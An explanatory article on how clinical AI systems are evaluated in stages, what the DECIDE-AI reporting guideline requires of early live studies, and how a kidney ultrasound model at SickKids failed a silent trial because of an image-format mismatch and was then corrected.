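# Staged evaluation of clinical AI and the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline

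## Why clinical AI is tested in stages

Clinical AI is software, mostly built by machine learning, that helps with patient care. It may read a scan, estimate the risk that someone on a ward will get worse, or suggest a dose. Most of it works as decision support, which means the system gives information or advice about a particular patient and a person decides. Researchers test these systems in stages, roughly as they test drugs, starting with stored data and ending with checks on systems in routine use. In 2022, an international group of experts published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for one of these stages, the first small-scale studies in which a system's output can affect real care. It lists what a study report must state but does not prescribe how researchers run the study, so a poor study can still satisfy it.

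Clinical AI is tested in stages because an algorithm can perform well in tests without helping clinicians or patients. When Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues presented DECIDE-AI in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022), some algorithms already matched human experts on stored data, but there was little good evidence that they improved clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes. The explanations they list include a lack of money and expertise, and neglect of both the early stages of clinical evaluation and human factors, the study of how people, tools and working conditions affect one another.

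Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials, of which 70 reported a positive result on their main measure. Most of the work was in medical imaging, and a main measure can be something like a detection rate, which doesn't show whether patients live longer or feel better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, they could link 34 to a registered trial and three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Their search relied on public databases and on trial links in the FDA's own summaries, so it will have missed studies that companies kept private or never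 registered. The true number of devices with outcome studies is probably above three, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that few authorised devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

The pattern is similar for language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) counted 11,628 papers on the use of these models in healthcare between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

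A score on stored data measures only the algorithm's performance. Clinics use an AI system, which is the algorithm together with the software and hardware through which people use it. Its effect also depends on the user, the clinician or patient who consults it to inform a decision. Incoming data may differ from the training data, a problem known as dataset shift, and Vasey and colleagues warn that even small differences can change clinical performance substantially. The system's advice may arrive after the doctor has acted. Users may ignore correct advice, or they may show automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong or to miss what it does not flag. For these reasons, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, want trials to compare people who have the tool with people who lack it. Comparing the tool with a doctor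 would not measure the effect of using it.

### The five stages

Suppose a company builds a system that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays. Its intended use (the condition, patients, users and setting the developer specifies) is detecting wrist fractures in adults in emergency departments, with junior doctors as the users. The company starts with in silico evaluation, running the algorithm on 20,000 old X-rays and comparing its marks with the radiologists' reports. In silent evaluation, or shadow mode, a hospital then connects the system to its own X-ray machines for three months, and the marks go to a research log that no treating doctor can open. This reveals that one portable machine stores its images sideways. In early live evaluation, ten junior doctors see the marks while they treat 200 patients. An observer notices that the doctors tend to stop looking once they have found the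 marked fracture, and so miss a second one, and the company redesigns the display. In a comparative trial, half of thirty hospitals are picked at random to use the system, and the outcome is missed fractures. The system does well and hospitals buy it. In the second year, post-deployment monitoring shows that missed fractures have risen wherever a hospital has replaced its X-ray machines.

In silico testing shows whether an algorithm can detect the pattern its developers are looking for. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and it does not affect anyone's treatment. Before measuring accuracy, Park and colleagues would check whether the records contain errors or gaps, represent the target patients, and reflect current practice. Developers must also choose the threshold at which the system raises an alarm, which takes clinical knowledge because missed cases and false alarms cause different kinds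 of harm. Some teams also have clinicians work through made-up cases. These simulations can expose overload or excessive trust in the system, but they cannot estimate its effect in real care. Stored data also cannot show how the system handles records as they arrive in a working hospital, some of them late or incomplete.

Silent evaluation addresses that last problem. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, write that a hospital can use it to learn how the system performs on local patients, whether the data stay secure, which risk thresholds suit the hospital, and whether the tool fits the workflow. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, adds how often the model meets patients it cannot handle. Patients run little risk because nobody treating them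 acts on the output, but this also means the stage cannot test how clinicians respond to it. In pathology, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent use can reveal technical failures and suggest where time might be saved, but it cannot directly establish that pathologists work less or report sooner.

Hospitals do not always get the full benefit of silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on the spot had established about the patient, and they reported relatively little about how people would interact with the tool. There was no formal guideline for such studies. Melissa McCradden leads an international project to write one and would like silent trials to become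 a mandatory step in adopting AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Early live evaluation begins when someone who can act on the system's output sees it. Researchers can then learn how the system performs in its users' hands, whether it is safe, and how it affects the working day. The system's mistakes can now affect patients, so teams keep the study small and record serious adverse events (deaths, hospital admissions or comparable harms during the study, whatever their cause). Vasey and colleagues treat users as study participants alongside patients, because a user's experience can alter the result. They also argue that teams cannot finish the human factors work beforehand, since even thorough testing outside the clinic will miss problems that arise inside it.

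An early live study usually cannot show that care with the system is better than care without it, because it has too few patients and users, and both vary. Many such studies still include a comparison group, most often the same clinicians working without the AI. The comparison can help researchers plan a larger trial, for instance by suggesting how big an effect to expect, but a favourable difference in a study of this size is weak evidence of benefit.

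Researchers address that question in the comparative trial, which exposes far more patients to the system. A doctor who has used the system on one patient may treat the next one differently even with the system switched off. To keep this from affecting the comparison, researchers can randomise whole clinics or hospitals, or introduce the system at one site after another, which is called a stepped-wedge design. In many trials, an independent data and safety monitoring board reviews the safety data along the way and can recommend stopping the trial.

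Even a good trial leaves rare harms and unfamiliar settings uncovered, and it tests a particular version of the software, which may be outdated by the time the results are published. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 58 randomised trials that named a language model in the title or abstract. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, and 62% tested a model family that its developer has since discontinued. They attribute the models' age more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because trials of families still in development used models no older than those in other kinds of study. That inference seems weak because it rests on 22 trials, and because a team can start with a current model that the developer discontinues before the results appear, in which case the analysis would wrongly attribute the model's age to the team's choice rather than to the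 delay.

Post-deployment monitoring can detect problems that trials miss. At this stage, the system's errors can harm any patient whose care it affects. The patients and the software change, and staff may start using the tool on people it was never meant for. Park and colleagues compare this to an antibiotic becoming less effective as resistance spreads. Problems can surface quickly. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. However, monitoring is a poor way to establish causes. If deaths fall after a hospital installs a system, the system may be responsible, or the hospital may have hired more nurses that year. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences.

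### Drugs, surgery and AI side by side

Vasey and colleagues drew the development paths of drugs, surgical innovations and clinical AI in a single figure. As a table, the comparison looks like this:

| Clinical AI | Drugs | Surgical innovation (IDEAL) |
|---|---|---|
| In silico evaluation | Preclinical tests | Stage 0 |
| Silent evaluation | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Early live evaluation | Phases 1 and 2 | Stages 1, 2a and 2b |
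| Comparative trial | Phase 3 | Stage 3 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Phase 4 | Stage 4 |

In phase 1, developers give a drug to 20 to 80 healthy volunteers to establish basic safety and the blood levels that different doses produce. In phase 2, they give it to up to 100 people who have the disease or might develop it, to look for an effect, a dose range and side effects. The figures for these two phases come from Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. Phase 3 trials, according to the FDA, enrol 300 to 3,000 people for one to four years to find out whether the drug benefits a specific population, and can reveal side effects too uncommon to appear earlier. Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval.

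IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study) is a framework for testing new operations and surgical devices, first published in 2009. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* (Ota, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes its stages. Stage 0 is work on simulators, cadavers or animals. In stage 1, very few surgeons try the idea on fewer than ten carefully selected patients. In stage 2a, a small group of surgeons develops the technique on a few more patients. In stage 2b, many surgeons learn and further refine it. Stage 3 is typically a randomised trial against standard treatment. Stage 4 uses registries to look for rare events and long-term results.

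Surgery is a closer model for clinical AI than drugs are. While a tablet has the same contents whoever hands it over, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* that an operation depends on the skill and experience of the surgeon and the whole team, and that surgeons keep modifying it in light of their first cases. Vasey and colleagues compare AI with surgery because in both the intervention changes during testing and the operators differ.

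The first of them affects what researchers may change and when. IDEAL treats an operation as still evolving up to the end of stage 2b and as stable from stage 3. The experts behind DECIDE-AI had mixed opinions about changing an AI system during a study, but the same division helps clarify the issue. In an early live study, a change that the team makes safely and reports openly can fit the tool to its users. An unplanned change during a comparative trial makes the result hard to interpret. The wrist-fracture company lost little by redesigning its display after 200 patients. If it had done so halfway through the thirty-hospital trial, each version would have been tested for only half of the trial.

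Differences between operators matter because users, like surgeons, have a learning curve, meaning their performance changes as they gain experience with the system. Their trust in the system also changes, whether or not that trust is justified. A trial that collects data from the first day therefore measures how beginners perform, and one that waits two months may get different results with the same software. Early live studies can help researchers decide when a trial should start collecting data.

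The comparison with surgery and drug testing is imperfect because neither has an equivalent of silent testing, the cheapest safeguard available for AI. Staged frameworks can also be misapplied. Ota and colleagues found that only five of 14 original neurosurgical studies citing the IDEAL papers had applied the framework correctly. One obstacle, according to *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*, is that researchers have to decide in advance which stage they are in. Surgical stages also need not follow in sequence, as *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* notes, and an AI system that keeps learning may need to repeat several kinds of testing at once.

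### Stages without agreed names

The stages of AI evaluation have no agreed names or boundaries. The silent stage has at least four names: silent trial, silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation. The review of heart-rhythm drugs separates a model's first tests from tests on data from other places and later dates, so it has six stages where the DECIDE-AI figure has five. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) starts earlier, with the general-purpose model that many different products may be built on. It then groups silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts as controlled deployment. That arrangement suits language models, but it makes it less clear when the output can affect patients.

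Abulibdeh and colleagues tie their own three phases to regulatory clearance. Phase 0, before clearance, tests the device on stored data from varied populations. Phase 1, around the time of clearance, is a prospective study of at least 500 people in real clinical work, with safety and usability among its measures. Phase 2 comes after clearance and requires trials at several centres, with at least 2,000 people and outcomes that matter to patients, so a device could reach ordinary patients before anyone had shown that it helped them. There is no separate silent phase, and the first required live study is larger than many early live evaluations would be. The authors give little justification for the threshold of 500. They say that nearly three-quarters of the registered trials they found were smaller and that such trials cannot detect differences between groups of patients, but they don't calculate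 how many people would be enough.

The phase numbers are also used inconsistently. Park and colleagues use phase 1 to mean tuning the algorithm and testing its usability, largely outside patient care, while Abulibdeh and colleagues use it for testing that involves hundreds of real patients. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "phase 1" whether anyone treating a patient saw the AI's output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* warns that studies with very different evidentiary reach are often cited together as though they supported the same claims about clinical use, and inconsistent labels make this mistake easier.

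## What the DECIDE-AI guideline asks studies to report

DECIDE-AI is a checklist with a paragraph explaining each item. It stands for Developmental and Exploratory Clinical Investigations of Decision Support Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence. It applies to the early live evaluation of any decision support system, whether the system detects, diagnoses, predicts or recommends treatment. The checklist has 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 subitems, and ten generic items that would suit almost any clinical study. According to *DECIDE-AI*, the project page of the IDEAL Collaboration, which is also behind the surgical framework, the guideline is meant to improve reporting on how systems perform when people first use them in real care, how safe they are before wider use, how they suit their users, and what a later trial will need.

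The DECIDE-AI project began after Baptiste Vasey, a doctoral student at Oxford, had to change plans. Vasey was developing an AI tool to help junior surgeons manage complications after operations, but the COVID-19 pandemic made it impossible to test the tool with hospital staff, as Vasey (2023) recounts in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*. While reviewing the literature, Vasey had found that researchers had no guidance on what to report when they first tried such a tool on real patients, and turned to that problem instead.

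### How the experts chose the items

A steering group of 12, including lead authors from other AI reporting guidelines, oversaw DECIDE-AI's development. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Guideline developers like this method because nobody can dominate the discussion by being senior or loud.

In the first round, in early 2021, 123 experts rated 54 draft items from 1 to 9. Scores of 7 to 9 meant an item was important and critical, 4 to 6 important but not critical, and 1 to 3 not important. The experts could also propose new items. In the second round, 138 experts, including 110 from the first, rated a revised list. Altogether, 151 people from 18 countries and 20 stakeholder groups contributed, including clinicians, engineers, statisticians, regulators, ethicists, hospital managers and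 patient representatives.

The survey produced many new ideas but hardly shortened the list. Only two of the 54 items, both about health economics, had a median score below 7. The team dropped them, added nine others and, after some merging and splitting, had 53. In the second round, every item had a median of at least 7. Around half of the participants wanted a guideline of 30 items or fewer, yet the vast majority scored more than 40 items high enough to recommend inclusion. This is predictable when participants rate items one at a time, since few people will call a sensible piece of information unimportant if they give up nothing by keeping it.

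A group of 16 people therefore made the hard choices at a consensus meeting, held online for three hours on each of three days in June 2021. They had more influence on the final list than the figure of 151 experts suggests. An item needed 80% of the votes cast, not counting blanks. The group rejected nine items, merged several others, and sometimes departed from the survey results. In the survey's second round, 99% of participants had scored "Describe the study design" 7 or more, but the group voted it out by 11 to 4 because it found the wording too generic and thought that other items covered the essentials. The group kept patient involvement by 13 votes to 1, although only 57% of survey participants had scored it 7 or more.

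Another 16 experts then assessed whether researchers could apply each AI-specific item and whether its explanation was clear. The team reworded 17 subitems in response. Nobody tried the draft on a study in progress, which Vasey concedes would have been a more realistic test.

Experts working in the United Kingdom were overrepresented, making up 52% of the first round, 53% of the second, and nine of the 16 people at the consensus meeting. The United States came next in both rounds, with about 15%. The second round had one participant from Kenya and one from South Africa. Vasey and colleagues attribute this imbalance partly to whom the steering group recommended and partly to who answered an open call, since 25 of the 30 volunteers were European. Only five patient representatives took part in the survey. One withdrew and another considered withdrawing, both because they found the questions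 too technical.

It is hard to know what difference a broader group would have made, but such a group might have included an item on how a system connects to the hospital's computers. The meeting rejected this item, although eight members voted for it and six against. Some members thought such details belonged in an instruction manual. Experts from clinics with slow or unreliable internet connections might have disagreed, though the final checklist does cover hardware and software failures during the study.

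### What the checklist covers

The guideline uses Arabic numerals for AI-specific items and Roman numerals for generic ones. The items follow the order of a scientific paper, so one subject can appear in the methods, results and discussion. They are easier to understand when grouped by subject and explained by the problems that could go unnoticed if a paper left the information out.

**Intended use (items 1, 2 and 15).** The title should identify the study as an early clinical evaluation of an AI system and name the problem it addresses. The introduction should describe the condition, the patients, the users, current practice, where the system fits into care, and its intended effects, including on patients' health. The discussion should state whether the results support the intended use. Suppose the wrist-fracture company from the previous section tests its system on adults treated by junior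 doctors, and then a hospital buys it for children seen by nurses. If the paper states the intended use, the hospital can see that the study offers little support for its plan. Current practice matters because the system's second opinion is worth more where a radiologist reads the X-ray the next day than where one reads it within minutes.

**Patients and users (items 3 and 9).** Authors should state how they recruited patients, how they decided on the number, and which patients and data they excluded. A team that discards blurred X-rays will make its system look more accurate, and may also remove the patients with whom doctors most needed help. Authors should also describe the participating patients and report how much input data was missing.

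Under the guideline, studies should report much the same information about users, because the experts decided to treat them as study participants. This includes how the team recruited the users, how experienced they were, and what training they had. Ten volunteers who like new technology and had a day's coaching from the company may do very well with a system that ordinary staff would struggle to use after a five-minute video. If a paper reports only that ten doctors took part, a hospital can't tell which kind of users they were.

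**The system, its inputs and its outputs (items 4 and 17).** Under item 4, a study should report the system's version and type of algorithm. It should also describe the population the system was trained on and its earlier test results, or cite a source for them. If a company published excellent accuracy figures for version 1 but then gave doctors version 3, a reader who wasn't told the version number would credit version 3 with version 1's results.

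The same item covers the input data, including how people enter them and what happens when some are missing. If software replaces a missing blood test with a normal value, it may rate a patient as low-risk because nobody did the test. Authors should also describe the output and how it looked to users, preferably with a picture, because users can behave differently when the same prediction appears as a flashing red banner rather than a small number in the corner of a screen. Item 17 covers whether and how other researchers can obtain the data and code.

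**Workflow (items 5 and 10b).** Studies should describe the setting, the point in care at which the system was used, and who made the final decision and how. They should also report significant changes that the system caused to staff's tasks or the patient's route through care. These details can reveal help that would end with the study. For example, if a research nurse entered all the data, doctors who liked the system might like it less on a ward where they had to enter the data themselves. The details can also show that the advice came too late to influence anyone. An earlier draft asked for a list of all the other clinical information that users could see, but the experts who tested the wording found this unrealistic, so readers may still not know what other information the doctors had.

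**Use and adherence (item 10a).** This subitem covers how much contact users had with the system, how often they used it, and whether they used it as planned. If doctors open the marks for only 60 of the 200 patients, a disappointing overall result could mean that the marks are unhelpful or that the doctors seldom looked at them. A good result would also be hard to interpret, because the doctors may have used the system only for the easy cases.

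**Changes to the system (item 11).** If the team alters the software or hardware during the study, it should report when and why, and what happened to outcomes afterwards. Suppose a system makes serious errors in 12 of the first 100 patients and, after an update, in 4 of the next 100. The combined error rate of 8% hides the difference between the two versions. The separate rates of 12% and 4% suggest that the update helped, although the doctors were also gaining experience.

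**Errors and harm (items 6, 13 and 16).** In the methods (item 6), studies should state how the team defined and found significant errors and malfunctions, and how it identified, analysed and reduced risks to patients. In the results (item 13), they should give the rate of each significant error, its apparent cause, whether it could be corrected, and any significant effect it might have had on care. They should also report risks and actual harm, including indirect harm, such as a longer wait for other patients because the system has slowed everyone down. In the discussion (item 16), they should explain what these findings imply about the system's safety and how to reduce the problems.

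How a team looks for harm matters as much as what it finds. A team that relies on busy doctors to report problems will find fewer than one that checks every decision against a later diagnosis, yet both could write that they observed no harm. The item also covers possible effects, because an error that an alert doctor catches may reach a patient when a tired doctor is on duty.

The consensus group combined separate draft items on malfunctions, wrong recommendations and human errors, but kept the emphasis on the source of each error. A doctor may receive a wrong dose recommendation because the algorithm misjudged the patient, because the server sent yesterday's blood results, or because the screen showed the units in an unfamiliar place. The patient may suffer the same harm in each case, but retraining the algorithm would fix only the first problem.

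Two of the group's other decisions weaken these items slightly. First, it limited them to "significant" errors. Authors therefore don't have to list every minor fault, such as a frozen screen, but they also decide what counts as significant, which is acceptable only if they give their definition, as item 6 requires. Second, the group removed a request to look for patterns in the errors, such as a higher rate in one group of patients, because most early studies are too small to detect such patterns reliably. That reason is statistically fair, but if all of a system's five errors occurred in patients with dark skin, a reader would want to know, and the later trial could investigate. Item VIII, on subgroups, would capture this only if the authors had planned to compare those groups.

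**Human factors (items 7 and 14).** Studies should describe how they examined people's use of the system, including the tasks and users involved. They should then report on usability, following a recognised standard, and on learning curves. Usability means how effectively and efficiently particular users can achieve particular goals in a particular setting, and how satisfied they are in doing so. An accurate system may still need 12 clicks in an emergency, and doctors who tolerate this while a researcher is watching may stop using the system a month later. Learning curves matter because an average can hide a difficult start. If each case takes ten minutes in the first week and four in the last, a hospital needs to plan for both.

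The survey had included users' workload alongside learning curves. The consensus group moved workload from that item to the explanation of usability, so authors who work only from the checklist can easily miss it. The explanations also lack examples of good reporting. Vasey reports that the team could not find satisfactory examples for every item, because so few early live studies existed, and decided to include none.

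Item 8 covers whether the team used any specific method to meet an ethical goal, such as checking that the algorithm treats groups of patients fairly. The ten generic items cover a structured abstract, the objectives, the protocol with its registration and ethics approval, the outcomes, the statistical methods, patient involvement in the research, the main results, results for planned subgroups, strengths and limitations, and conflicts of interest. These familiar requirements guard against common problems. For example, if a team planned to measure missed fractures but made doctors' satisfaction its headline result, a reader can discover this by comparing the paper with the protocol.

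### One study reported twice

Item 12 deals with agreement between the user and the system. It asks how often users agreed, when and why they did something else, and, where applicable, when the system's advice changed their mind. It belongs with item 13, because agreement is good only when the advice is right. The early live study of the wrist-fracture system, with its ten junior doctors and 200 patients, can show how much difference the two items make. A weak report might read:

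> Doctors agreed with the system in 92% of cases. The system functioned well and there were no serious adverse events.

An adequate report of the same invented study would be longer:

> The system analysed X-rays from 190 of the 200 patients. The other ten never reached it because of a network fault, which the hospital repaired in the second week. Doctors recorded their own reading before they saw the system's marks. The study team later compared the system's output and the doctors' final decisions with the radiologists' reports. Doctors and the system agreed on whether the wrist was broken in 175 of 190 patients (92%). In 14 of these, the doctor had changed an initial reading after seeing the marks, correctly in 11 and wrongly in three. In six of the 175, both were wrong, missing four fractures and seeing two that did not exist. Doctors overruled the system in 15 patients and were right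 in 12. In seven of those 12, the system had marked an old, healed fracture, and in five it had missed a new one. In the other three, doctors dismissed a real fracture that the system had marked. The system was therefore wrong about whether the wrist was broken in 18 of 190 patients (9%), and doctors corrected 12 of these errors. In three further patients, doctors treated the marked fracture and missed a second, unmarked one, apparently because they had stopped looking. In all, ten patients went home with a missed fracture and two with an unnecessary cast. The hospital recalled all 12 within three days, and none needed admission. The company will change the display to prompt doctors to check the rest of the image.

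Every statement in the weak report is true. The doctors agreed with the system 92% of the time, and nobody died or went into hospital. But the report omits that 12 patients received the wrong treatment and that the doctors and the system sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The three doctors who abandoned a correct reading may have shown automation bias, and reporting only the high agreement rate would make that look like success.

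The longer report also shows that the company needs to teach the algorithm to recognise healed fractures, find out why it misses some new ones, and redesign the display. The report cannot establish whether the doctors would have missed the second fractures anyway, because nobody observed them treating similar patients without the system. The detail in the report also depends on how the team ran the study. If the doctors had not written down their first reading, the team would not have known how often the system changed a doctor's mind.

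### What the experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed on several points, both in the survey and at the consensus meeting. One was comparison groups, which they made optional, so studies need to report comparative results only if they have them (item VII). Planners of a later trial can often get what they need from existing records of care without the system. The decision seems right for a study whose main purpose is to find problems, but as the wrist example shows, it is often unclear without a comparison which errors the system caused.

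Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that trust affects how much a system influences decisions, but the consensus group voted ten to three against an item on trust. It also voted nine to five against an item on interpretability, which is how well users can understand how a system arrived at its output. The main reason for both votes was that researchers had no accepted way to measure either. Some experts also argued that an output can be clinically useful whether or not anyone can interpret it.

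The argument about measurement is stronger for a trust score than for behaviour. The first draft of the checklist described changes in trust as changes in how often users overrode the system's recommendations. A team can still report the weekly override rate under item 12. This would be an imperfect measure, since doctors may also override a system less because it has improved or because they are tired, but it would be more informative than reporting nothing. Vasey and colleagues see the two omissions as a sign that consensus guidelines tend to be conservative, and they want further research before a later version.

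The experts also disagreed about human factors. Some thought researchers should study them before a system reaches the clinic and report them separately. The group kept the items because early work cannot catch everything, but the margin was not large. The item on methods passed with 85% of the vote, and another item, on discussing the human factors results, failed with 77%.

The guideline allows researchers to modify a system during the study if they report each change under item 11. This is reasonable because teams are asked to look for faults and should be able to correct them.

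The choice to leave out an item on the algorithm's performance on its own was less obvious. In the second round of the survey, 74% of participants gave this item at least 7, but people at the meeting voted nine to three against keeping it. They worried that it would distract from the decisions people make with the system's help, which are what affect patients, and that the data might be impractical to collect. Yet a reader who learns that doctors performed poorly with a system will want to know whether the system gave bad advice or the doctors ignored good advice. Authors can answer that question if they report items 12 and 13 as fully as in the invented example, but not if they give only an agreement rate and a short list of errors.

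The last objection was that the list was too long for one paper. DECIDE-AI has 27 items, or 38 if subitems are counted separately. The group replied that authors can refer to a protocol or an earlier paper and put details in supplementary files. It added that authors need not have studied everything on the list. For example, a team that did not examine learning curves satisfies item 14b by saying so and explaining why.

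Allowing studies to comply by reporting what they omitted makes the guideline practicable but limits what it can achieve, because a paper could report many omissions and still comply. Readers would still know what was missing, rather than having to guess whether the researchers had looked for a problem and found none. Vasey expects the next version to remove items that have become obsolete or too burdensome.

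### What the guideline leaves to others

DECIDE-AI covers how a study is reported, so following it doesn't prove that the study is good. For example, a company might test its system on 12 patients, choose its own employees as the users, and ask them afterwards whether they noticed any errors. An accurate description of all this would meet the relevant items, but the study would still be poor. To judge a study's quality, readers need guidance on methods and tools for assessing the risk of bias. The checklist can still improve research, because a team that reads it while planning a study may realise that it has no way of detecting errors.

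The guideline also names no regulatory process. Its first draft was aligned with information that regulators commonly require, its explanations discuss regulation, and the consensus group included an employee of the United Kingdom's medicines and devices regulator. But rules differ between countries, and regulators deciding whether to allow a product on the market do not always ask the same questions as scientists. At the meeting, nine people wanted authors to state the system's stage of development and regulatory approval and six did not, a majority that fell short of 80%. Authors can therefore follow every item without stating whether the system had approval, which is surprising because stating it would take little space.

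Other guidelines cover the stages before and after early live evaluation. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI appeared in 2020. TRIPOD-AI, now called TRIPOD+AI, and STARD-AI were still in preparation when DECIDE-AI came out. All four extend older guidelines for medical research in general.

| Guideline | Stage | Studies it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-AI | Before live use | Development, validation and updating of prediction models |
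| STARD-AI | Before live use | Studies of diagnostic accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI | Early live evaluation | Any study design |
| SPIRIT-AI | Comparative trial | Protocols of randomised trials |
| CONSORT-AI | Comparative trial | Results of randomised trials |

DECIDE-AI differs from the other guidelines mainly in covering a stage of evaluation rather than a type of study. The wrist-fracture company would use STARD-AI to report how accurately its system read 20,000 old X-rays, and DECIDE-AI to report the study with ten doctors. For its thirty-hospital trial, it would follow SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the results. A stage-based guideline was unusual, and some experts objected that early live studies already had guidelines. STROBE, for instance, covers studies that follow a group of people over time, and CONSORT has an extension for pilot trials. Vasey replies that none of these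 covers everything that matters at this stage, such as changes to the system and learning curves. Authors can use one of them together with DECIDE-AI.

DECIDE-AI does not cover silent evaluation or post-deployment monitoring, although many of its items would be useful for both. It also excludes systems that act without a person making the decision, such as a screening program that refers patients by itself. The steering group believed AI would support clinicians rather than replace them for the foreseeable future, and it built the checklist around the user. For an autonomous system, the items on errors and harm would still apply, but those on agreement and learning curves mostly would not.

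In November 2026, the register kept by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, still listed only the 2022 guideline by Vasey and colleagues and a Spanish translation of its checklist, with no revision or extension. In 2023, Vasey expected work on the next version to begin within five to ten years, with another Delphi survey and an early effort to recruit experts from countries that had few or none the first time. The current checklist predates the wide use of language models in medicine. Its reporting items include a system's version and inputs but do not mention the written instructions that developers give a language model, even though changing them can change its answers without any change to the model itself.

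## A kidney ultrasound model tested silently before use

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys that develops when urine does not drain properly. Doctors often find it before birth. More than 80% of these children never need surgery, according to Khondker, Hua and colleagues (2025) in *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*. Others have an obstruction that a surgeon must relieve. To identify those children, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a diuretic renogram, a nuclear scan that exposes the child to radiation and can require a needle in a vein and a catheter in the urethra.

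A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) built a model that uses early ultrasounds to identify which children need surgery. The model takes two images of a kidney, one lengthwise and one crosswise, and estimates the probability of an obstruction that needs surgery. It also highlights the parts of the image that most affected the estimate. Clinicians were meant to use it during appointments to help choose tests and advise families. The team first ran the model silently on new patients, and it failed completely. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the failure and how the team corrected it.

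### How the team ran the evaluation

The original data consisted of 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, most of whom had several scans. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child's records showed an operation to relieve the obstruction.

The first silent round ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 scans from 150 children. Clinic staff treated the children as usual. A separate research team put the ultrasound images through the model and recorded its predictions, which the clinical team could not see. The researchers later compared the predictions with the clinicians' decisions about which children to operate on. Hiding the predictions kept the model from affecting the children's care. It also kept the comparison fair, because if surgeons had seen the predictions and followed them, the model would have seemed accurate for having influenced the decisions it was judged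 against.

After correcting the model, the team retrained it on the original data and the data from the first silent round. They then tested it on 711 scans from 202 other children in a second silent round.

Surgery is an imperfect measure of obstruction because, as Kwong and colleagues acknowledge, the decision to operate depends on families' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. When Khondker and colleagues tested related models at several hospitals, 12% of children in the Toronto silent group had the operation, compared with 5% at Stanford and 67% in Philadelphia. The researchers suspect that the hospitals differed both in which patients entered the data and in when surgeons chose to operate. Follow-up was also limited. The Toronto paper appeared in August 2022, so the team could have followed children who joined in December 2020 for at most 20 months. If a child needed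 surgery later than that, a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

### Why the model failed

The table shows three measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it doesn't flag. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

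| Model | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent round | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and kidney side added | First silent round | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image format corrected | First silent round | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Format corrected, age and side added | First silent round | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
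| Format corrected, retrained | Second silent round | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Format corrected, age and side added, retrained | Second silent round | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent round, the original model flagged every kidney as obstructed and was wrong about 387 of the 523 scans. Clinicians who trusted it would have had reason to order more tests for every child.

The team considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks compared with 61 in the original data. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after they were cropped and adjusted for brightness and contrast in the same way. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

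The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. JPEG discards some detail, unlike PNG, so the same scan can have different pixel values in the two formats. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.84. Adding age and side raised it only to 0.85. Kwong and colleagues do not explain why the model was so sensitive to the format.

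Dataset shift is often discussed as a change in patients, and the patients here had changed. A team that considered only that explanation might have spent months collecting data from younger infants without solving the problem. The mix of ultrasound machines had also changed, with Philips machines producing 60% of the original scans but only 23% of those in the first silent round. The paper doesn't test whether this contributed to the drop in performance, although correcting the format left little of the drop to explain.

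### What the corrected model could do

The second round is the fairer test of the correction because the team had chosen it by studying the first round. The model that used age and side was good at ruling out an obstruction but poor at confirming one. With 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity, it flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys, but also about 293 of the 636 others, so only one in five flags was correct. Of the 345 scans that it cleared, about 343 showed kidneys that did not need surgery.

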